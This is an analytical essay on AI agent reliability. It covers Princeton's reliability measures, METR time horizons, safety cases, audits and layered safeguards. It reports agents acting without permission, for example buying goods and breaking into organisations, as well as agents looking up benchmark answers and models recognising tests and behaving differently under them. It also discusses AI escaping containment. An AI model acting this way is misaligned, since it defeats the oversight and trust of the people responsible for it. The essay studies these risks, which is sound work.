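Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but the developers of a neural network write a training procedure, which adjusts up to billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that these examples take the place of a written specification. Thousands of pictures of pedestrians don't define a pedestrian, so they leave open how the network should classify someone in a carnival costume.

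Nobody can read the numbers in a trained AI model as a design. After the Therac-25 accidents, investigators could find the code that caused the overdoses. The National Academies committee says the size of the largest models and their training data has so far made it virtually impossible to trace errors this way.

The same model can also behave differently each time. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can often switch this off, but the output may still vary. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change one word, and an agent that takes a different step early on may reach a very different result.

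*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why engineers can't simply apply the classical definition of reliability to agents. The definition assumes that people agree on what counts as a failure, what the system will have to do and under what conditions. But an agent may reach the right answer by an unsafe route, and it may meet web pages and requests that nobody listed in advance.

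### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries, and *pass^k* is the chance that it succeeds every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, they are

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose that an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and tries each one five times. Then

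1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.9997, while 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33.

The agent solves nearly every task at least once but only a third of them every time. A developer could truthfully say that it can do almost every task in the test, even though a customer who needs the same job done every day could reasonably call it unreliable.

Suppose another agent always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20. Its average is also 80%, and so are both of its repeated-success measures. This agent is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

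Real agents fall between these cases. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeat runs of 50 tasks in which the score changed on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady, Anthropic's Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet's scores hardly moved on most tasks but changed a great deal on some. Nearly a quarter of the variation in its recorded scores came from which run the testers happened to save. Anyone looking only at the average would have missed this, because the tasks that went worse the second time roughly cancelled out those that went better, and the average barely changed.

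### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and his colleagues work at Princeton, and two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They tested agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

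The group's February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The group took four properties from safety engineering and divided them into twelve measures.

| Property | What it means | How the group tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way each time | Five runs of every task, comparing results, steps and costs |
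| Robustness | Small changes don't throw it off | Reworded instructions, new data formats and tools that sometimes fail |
| Predictability | Its confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | The agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | It breaks few rules and does little harm when it does | GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, looks for violations in records of the runs |

One measure of consistency compares the results of the five runs. If a share *p* of them succeed, the task scores

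(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>.

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four out of five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. (The preprint's formula wrongly gave zero to any task with mixed results, and the group corrected it after readers noticed the mistake.) With only five runs, luck affects the score, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would still score 0.2 on average.

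Predictability includes *calibration* and *discrimination*. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

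The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The group reports safety separately, so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a rare but disastrous failure.

### Accuracy rose faster than the reliability score

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents' accuracy (the share of tasks completed correctly) ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, by causaLens, reports that accuracy on the GAIA benchmark rose by about 0.21 a year and the reliability score by about 0.03. CausaLens sells AI agents, and its figures describe the February preprint, before the correction.

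Newer models show a similar pattern. For the final version, the group added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Their reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These tests aren't an independent replication, because the same researchers ran them with the same methods.

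Some parts of the score improved more than others. Recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules. Most agents handle tool failures well, but rewording an instruction can still make them fail a task they would otherwise complete. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach the same problem.

Discrimination, meaning how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong, remains poor. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent got four out of five tasks right, but its discrimination score was 0.54, one of the two lowest.

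The best agents followed all the rules on about 99% of tasks. That may be good enough for an assistant whose work someone checks. But an agent with that record handling 10,000 airline requests a day would break at least one rule on about 100 of them. In the simulated airline, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

### What the gap means

The study uses "reliability" in an unusual way, since engineers usually mean something closer to accuracy by it. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while their reliability measures concern what those failures are like. They designed the measures so that a more accurate agent wouldn't automatically score higher.

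The least accurate agent failed on five tasks out of six, yet it scored 0.80 for giving the same result each time, mostly because it kept failing. That was a higher score than ten of the other agents got.

Agents fail much less often on the study's tasks than they used to, but people still find it hard to predict which tasks the agents will fail. That matters a lot to a company deciding what to delegate, since it can't set aside the difficult cases if it doesn't know which ones they are.

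The gap is also smaller than it first appears, because even weak agents had fairly high reliability scores. The least accurate agent scored 0.69 on reliability and the most accurate scored 0.85, which is 52% of the way from 0.69 to a perfect score. On accuracy, the most accurate agent was 76% of the way from the least accurate agent's score to a perfect one. Reliability still lagged, but far less than causaLens's yearly figures for GAIA suggest.

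Rabanser and his co-authors give three reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Agents might also become so accurate that nobody minds if the remaining failures are unpredictable. And reliability might be improving quickly enough, even if accuracy is improving faster. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach a perfect reliability score in about three years.

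They doubt that reliability will keep pace with capability, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. Getting from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as getting from 90% to 99%. They think that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and that agents based on language models aren't on track to do so. They acknowledge that this is a forecast. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, warns against concluding from better test scores that developers have solved these problems, or from the problems that progress has stopped.

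### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a task would take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the task length at which a model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. Most of the tasks involve software or research.

For years, the two horizons grew at about the same rate, but in 2025 the 50% horizon began to grow faster. On the original set of tasks, it rose almost fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, from about an hour to nearly five hours. The 80% horizon less than doubled, from about 15 minutes to about 27 minutes.

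The gap was widening on these figures, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty. METR also reads the 50% and 80% horizons off a single curve fitted to all of a model's results. If a model fails a few short tasks for odd reasons, the curve becomes flatter and the two horizons move apart.

Values for the most recent models are even less certain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its expanded set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and the following month METR (2026) called that set "nearly saturated". Testers can't tell where a model starts to fail if it completes almost everything they give it, and METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It has also corrected an error in its modelling. So nobody can say with confidence whether the gap has closed since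 then.

### Why neither horizon shows 99.9% reliability

It is tempting to extend METR's curve to higher success rates. The curve has the form

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *b* was about 1. A 15-minute task is a quarter of its one-hour horizon, so the odds are four to one, or 80%.

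On the same curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would reach a 99.9% success rate, or odds of 999 to one, on tasks that take a person 3.6 seconds. Opus 4.5, whose curve was flatter, would reach it on tasks that take about an eighth of a second. No one could do any task in that time, and the result would make the stronger model less reliable than the weaker one. The curve can't be trusted so far from the data, so the calculation doesn't measure either model's reliability.

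Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in a thousand. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that METR ran each model about eight times on each task. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so a perfect record on one task can't distinguish a 90% success rate from a 99.9% one. Combining results from many tasks gives more runs but averages easy tasks with hard ones.

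The tests would have to be more dependable, too. If the answer key is wrong for one task in a hundred, an agent that does every task correctly can't score 99.9%. Nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks had errors.

METR's horizons also share a limit with average accuracy: alone, they don't show users how consistently an agent succeeds on a given task. An 80% success rate could mean that the agent always succeeds on four tasks in five, or that it succeeds four times in five on every task.

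### What the National Academies found

The National Academies committee compared machine learning with the standards for aircraft, medical robots and other machines that can injure people. It noted that the best image recognition program was wrong 3% of the time on a standard test, whereas safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of one in a billion. The program's error rate was 30 million times higher than that.

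The comparison is rough. The 97% comes from a 2019 program, appears to count the program as correct if the right answer is among its five best guesses, and is a rate per picture rather than per hour. But the gap is so large that these limitations don't change the committee's conclusion that existing machine learning methods can't close it alone.

The committee therefore wants engineers to build systems that stay safe when a trained component makes a mistake. For example, a car can use radar and lidar to detect an obstacle that its camera program missed. Waymo's injury record suggests that this approach can work. A trained component could also output an uncertainty estimate for each input, so that the rest of the system can slow down or hand over control when uncertainty is high. For this to work, the estimates must distinguish the component's likely mistakes from its correct outputs, which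 today's agents do not do well.

This also depends on the training data including every important way in which new situations might differ from familiar ones, which nobody can fully check before a system goes into use. The committee recommends that engineers keep detecting unfamiliar cases once the system is in use, collect data on them and retrain it.

Large language models have some advantages for safety-critical systems, such as translating requirements from ordinary language into formal specifications. But the National Academies committee judged that their performance fell short of safety standards, partly because they invent false information and tell users what they seem to want to hear. Its report didn't focus on chatbots and described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, so its judgement of their abilities is out of date. Its points about missing specifications and untraceable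 errors still apply. The committee did not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with machine learning components.

### Agents that acted without permission

Early failures of agents in real use were mostly small. Rabanser and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought some for $31.43 without asking him to confirm, even though OpenAI's safeguard required it to ask. A chatbot that New York City launched for businesses gave wrong and differing answers to ten journalists who asked the same question.

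The incidents of 2026 were more serious. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

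A failure rate can't be calculated from these incidents without knowing how many times the companies ran their agents without trouble. The incidents do show that failures have become more serious, since an agent that can break into a company's network can do far more damage than one that buys the wrong groceries. The pauses are also evidence that developers respond to failures, as people who trust engineers to learn from mistakes would expect.

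For systems that act on the world, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding recoverability and governability to the Princeton group's four properties. People need to be able to undo what an agent has done and to keep it under control. An agent could score well on consistency and still do badly on both.

### When a model recognises a test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

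The Princeton group found a simpler version of the problem in its own work. Some file names included the benchmark's name, which identified the test. Agents could access a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to websites that had copies of the answers. The group removed the name and the answers and blocked common sites hosting copies. It reports that the overall trend still held in the final version.

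Recognising a test can't give a model an ability it lacks, unless the model looks up the answers. Recognising the test is a bigger problem for measures of safety, which depend on what the model chooses to do. If a model recognises a safety test every time, running it five times will give consistent results but little indication of what the model would do elsewhere. Testers can make their tests more realistic or study records of real use, but those records exist only after people have started to rely on the system.

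## How far the record of earlier technologies carries over to advanced AI

LeCun compares advanced AI to a turbojet and expects engineers to make it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a space probe and expect the first attempt that matters to fail. They have chosen different *reference classes*, the sets of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out.

### How the choice of comparison changes the forecast

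| Reference class | Record | Forecast if AI is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Passengers' risk of death per boarding fell 39-fold in about 50 years | Many early disasters, then steady improvement |
| New rockets | Falcon 1 failed on its first three flights, and four of Ariane 5's first 14 went wrong | The first uses often fail |
| Industrial chemicals | Bans or agreed phase-outs came 16 to 100 years after early warnings | Harm builds up slowly and people respond late |
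| Consumer software | Developers keep adding faults and repairing them | Constant small failures and an occasional huge one |
| Self-driving cars | Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Safe use in limited conditions, if developers expand slowly |

Self-driving cars are the closest match in technology, since they also rely on neural networks, but they only drive, while people can give a general-purpose agent almost any task. Similar technology probably matters less than whether people notice failures, survive them and can try again. By that standard, a chatbot resembles consumer software, and a system that could resist being switched off resembles a space probe, even if developers trained both in the same way.

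Someone who is unsure which class applies can't just use the likeliest one. Suppose a person is 90% confident that a new AI system will be as safe as a modern airliner, which has a fatal accident about once in 5.6 million flights. They give the other 10% to the possibility that it will be like an early Ariane 5. The chance that its first use fails is then about

0.1 × 4/14 ≈ 0.03,

or 3%, and almost all of it comes from the less likely class. Making airliners ten times safer would not change this figure, but halving the doubt about which class applies would halve it.

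### A hundred successes and a different 101st

Suppose a company has released 100 AI systems without a serious failure. By the rule for failure-free tests, it can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/100, or 3%. If the next release is like the others, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it about a 1% chance of failing.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the next release is so different that the record tells us nothing about it, and that it would then fail 30% of the time. Its overall chance of failing is

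0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07.

If the company had made 1,000 clean releases, this would fall only to about 0.06. More experience with the old kind of system hardly lowers the risk, because most of the risk comes from the new kind.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years, said in an NPR interview that the company's habit of releasing models and learning from the results worked well for chatbots (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). But he thinks agents, which take actions in the world, need far more care than OpenAI was giving them.

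The first flight of the Ariane 5, in June 1996, is the classic case of a good record that did not carry over. Its navigation program, reused from the Ariane 4, converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The programmers had protected some conversions against overflow but not this one, because they wanted to save computing time and the number could never get that large on the Ariane 4.

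The Ariane 5 built up sideways speed about five times as fast as the Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, a number related to that speed overflowed and the navigation computer shut down. The backup ran the same program and had already failed in the same way. The main flight computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. The calculation that failed served no purpose after liftoff on the Ariane 5. The engineers knew the new rocket's trajectory, but nobody had tested the navigation system with it.

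Boeing made a similar inference about the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, it argued to regulators that MCAS's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

### Parnas and the Eastport group on software nobody can test

The Ariane engineers could have run the missing test, but Parnas argued in 1985 that no such test was possible for missile defence software. The programmers could not know what the missiles and decoys would look like, because the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. They also could not know which sensors and weapons would still be working. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear war beforehand, and a real one would end too quickly for anyone to repair the program.

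Parnas thought other military software was unreliable at first and became reliable because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. He did not expect better methods to replace this experience. Mathematical proof would not help either, because a proof needs a specification, which would rest on guesses about the enemy.

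The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*, published that December by the panel David Parnas had resigned from, agreed that nobody could test the whole missile defence short of a war. But it argued that nobody had tested America's nuclear missiles all at once either, and people trusted them because each missile works independently. If one type hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of those missiles to hit in a war.

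The group wanted engineers to design the defence in the same way. Small clusters of satellites would choose their own targets with little coordination. Preliminary simulations suggested that this would take only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination. Engineers could test each cluster separately and infer how the whole defence would perform. A fault in one cluster would not spread to the others, and equipment from different manufacturers would be unlikely to share faults.

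The weakness is the assumption that failures are independent. If 1,000 missiles each have a separate 80% chance of hitting, about 800 will hit, and the number will almost certainly be between 760 and 840. But a shared condition might make them all miss on one day in five, while they all hit on the other days. The average would still be 800, and testing one missile on each of 20 days could still produce 16 hits, but there would be a one-in-five chance that none of the 1,000 hit. An enemy would look for such a condition, for instance a decoy that fools every satellite. Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, showed that even separate teams of programmers make some of the same mistakes.

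The two sides also had different goals in mind. Parnas considered whether the defence could meet President Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which would require extreme confidence that it would work. The Eastport group expected early versions only to make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed, and stopping half of the missiles might achieve that. The United States never built the full system, so neither argument was tested in war.

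Both arguments are useful for AI. Tests on separate parts are good evidence if people can tolerate some failures, but if a single failure would be intolerable, engineers also have to rule out shared causes of failure, which is much harder.

### Whether AI has to work the first time it matters

LeCun and his opponents disagree about whether one failure of advanced AI could be that serious. Their positions rest on different assumptions.

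| | LeCun | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Engineers will improve AI in steps that are small enough to learn from | At some point AI becomes able to kill everyone, however gradually it gets there |
| Containment | Developers can build in objectives that the system has to obey | A system with the wrong goals could escape, and nobody could then switch it off |
| Warning signs | Early failures show what needs fixing | A weak system's behaviour may not show how a much stronger one will behave |

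Gradual progress alone does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares. As Adler points out, they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or what steps will lead to it. They also think people could solve the problem with enough trial and error, and they want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. But they worry that trial and error stops working once a failure can kill everyone. LeCun therefore has to show that the lessons from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones.

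In his interview with TIME, LeCun also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He thinks humans have that wish because they evolved in social hierarchies, and he gives orangutans as an example of intelligent animals without it. This answers people who expect AI to want power for its own sake, but it is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that a system with some other unintended goal could still have reasons to get rid of people, such as that people use resources it needs or might build a rival. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which can be explained without assuming that they wanted to dominate anyone.

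A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether people can recover. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents since 1959, and the industry could learn from every one. Suppose engineers needed to see 645 serious AI failures before they made AI as safe as flying, and each failure had a 1% chance of being one from which humanity could not recover. The chance of getting through them all would be

0.99<sup>645</sup> ≈ 0.0015,

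or about 1 in 650. If they needed only ten failures, it would be about 90%. Learning from failure is therefore a good plan if the lessons come cheaply and early, or if almost every failure is survivable.

People who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction may still agree that containment will fail. Adler quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic risk but expects an AI system to escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage. Lee doubts that it could kill everyone. If he is right, people will get another chance to contain AI, but only after serious harm.

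The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. LeCun can point out that serious warnings came while people could still stop the systems and repair the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the containment failed even though these systems were much weaker than superintelligence. The incidents can't show how a system would behave once it could resist correction, because none of these systems could.

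### Systems that may recognise a test

A reactor works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. But Robinson warns in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* that AI models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently once people are using them.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent for an AI system that behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed the cars to recognise an official emissions test and to cut their pollution only then. Researchers noticed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the behaviour into the software, where investigators could look for it, but nobody can read a trained model in the same way. For the most dangerous behaviour, waiting to see what happens in real use may also be too late.

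Passing tests is also weaker statistical evidence of reliability if the system can recognise that it is being tested. If a system passes 3,000 tests in a row, testers can usually be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved better in those than it otherwise would, only the other 300 count, and testers can be equally confident only that it fails less than once in 100 uses. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no limit on how often it fails elsewhere.

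### Shared faults, fast releases and competition

The CrowdStrike crash showed that identical copies of ordinary software can fail together. AI could spread the problem further because many products depend on the same few models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the company maintaining a model may change it without warning the companies that use it. Unlike an airline, which knows which version of its flight software it has installed, a hospital that uses an outside company's model may not know that the model has changed.

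Developers can release a new version of an AI model within days, whereas airliners keep much the same design for decades. Frequent releases let developers repair faults quickly, but leave less time to gather evidence on each version. If a developer updates a model every week, each version's record is at most a week long.

Competition is the least novel of these differences. Steamboat owners overrode safety devices to get more work out of their engines, and Kroll and colleagues find the same rush and bad incentives in many later disasters. Adler adds that the head of an AI company may carry on because they sincerely believe their project is the least bad of many. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a person should say openly that it would be better to stop every project, including their own.

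In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the plan. A public endorsement does not oblige a company to slow down, and its rivals still have reason to watch whether it does.

Kroll and colleagues think AI as a whole is less novel than many people assume. They define an AI system to include the people, incentives and organisations around the model, and argue that safety engineers already know how to assess such systems. They are persuasive about organisations, but they reject the question of whether AI itself could cause a disaster instead of answering it. None of their older cases involves a machine that may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

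### AI that helps with its own safety

Unlike steam boilers, AI systems can help with safety work. They already find vulnerabilities and write proofs, so people's ability to make AI safe might grow along with its power. This is probably the best reason to think AI could do better than the older record suggests.

Help from AI is most reliable where people can easily check it, as they can with formal proofs. Few answers about the safety of advanced AI are that easy to check. If developers ask one model whether another is safe, and both learned from similar data and training, the two may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. A model with the wrong goals might also give bad advice on purpose.

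Parnas said programs that write other programs would be no help with missile defence, because nobody had enough information to write a trustworthy specification.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Engineers in nuclear power and several other industries write *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965. AI researchers began adapting them around 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

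A typical safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments. A claim might be that a model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, and the evidence might be that testers tried to get such help and failed. An argument is then needed to connect the two, such as a reason why attackers would also fail.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" but leaving out much of the method. They found one framework that supported a claim directly with evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Their main objection is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its development, and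 test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents written to approve a decision that someone has already made.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Presumably someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look harder for support than for problems. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair defence of the method, but a company that wants to release its product may still write a one-sided case, so the reply holds only if someone independent reviews the case.

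Applying the full method to AI is difficult. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases assume engineers know what the system should do, can predict how it will behave and can freeze the design after approval. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Feakins and colleagues want developers to argue from careful design, but developers don't design most of a model's abilities the way engineers design a turbine blade. They can still justify the choices they do make, such as what data to leave out.

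Lee and colleagues propose templates that allow for this. When there is no agreed set of right answers, one template compares a new system with the people or software it would replace. Another requires developers to revise the case after each update. Their example is a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts, where an error can be costly and unfair but people can usually reverse it. "No worse than before" is a useful standard there, but it is much less useful for an ability that no earlier system had, because there is nothing suitable to compare it with.

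### Outside audits

Independent auditors could check a company's safety case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors at the lowest level depend heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out any significant deception by it. In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading companies move to the second level soon, but say the top two are not yet feasible.

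They want auditors to examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. This would cover the kind of accident that happened in 2026, when models broke out during tests. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so they want its findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, which gives them relevant experience but also an interest in more audits.

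Even a perfect audit of a company would leave some questions open. Auditors can establish that the company reported its tests honestly, but the model may still have recognised that it was being tested.

### Robinson's case for layers of protection

Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. He argues that the inevitable errors do more harm as the technology becomes more capable. His alternative is "something much closer to perfection the first time", as excerpted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

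According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, the former employee expects people to keep making mistakes. He wants AI companies to work like airports and nuclear plants, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other safeguards will catch the error. He also thinks a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single nuclear meltdown.

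This is good advice about human error. It is less certain to work against a capable AI system. Suppose there are three barriers, and each fails on one attempt in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But a model that can break through one barrier may well have the skill to break through the next. If it then defeats each remaining barrier half the time, the chance becomes

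0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025,

or one in 400. Adding more barriers of the same kind would help much less than the first calculation suggests.

Robinson recognises this limit. He told WBOI that a system might become better at escaping its container than people are at keeping it in. People would then have to rely on the system wanting to do the right thing, he said, and he thinks the industry has not even properly defined that goal. The comparison with nuclear power is also less reassuring here, because nuclear engineers added many of their safeguards after accidents.

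### Which conditions of the safe industries AI meets

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Many small failures to learn from | Yes |
| People notice the failures | Partly. A break-in is usually noticeable, but a plausible wrong answer may not be |
| Outsiders investigate and publish | Partly. They have reported on some incidents, but companies control most of their access |
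| Someone can enforce the rules | Weakly in the United States, where leading companies promised in September to regulate themselves |
| The design stays the same after approval | No |
| One human error can't cause a disaster | No, in Robinson's judgement |
| People can recover from the worst failure | So far, but they may not always be able to |

Companies and governments could change several of these answers without a scientific breakthrough. They could give investigators more access, make the rules binding, release new models less often and add independent safeguards. But knowing what to do doesn't mean they will do it soon. Congress took 35 years after the first British inquiry to pass an effective steamboat law.

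Other conditions depend on unfinished research. Testers can't reliably stop a capable model from recognising a test, and no one knows how capable a system would have to be before people could no longer recover from its failure.
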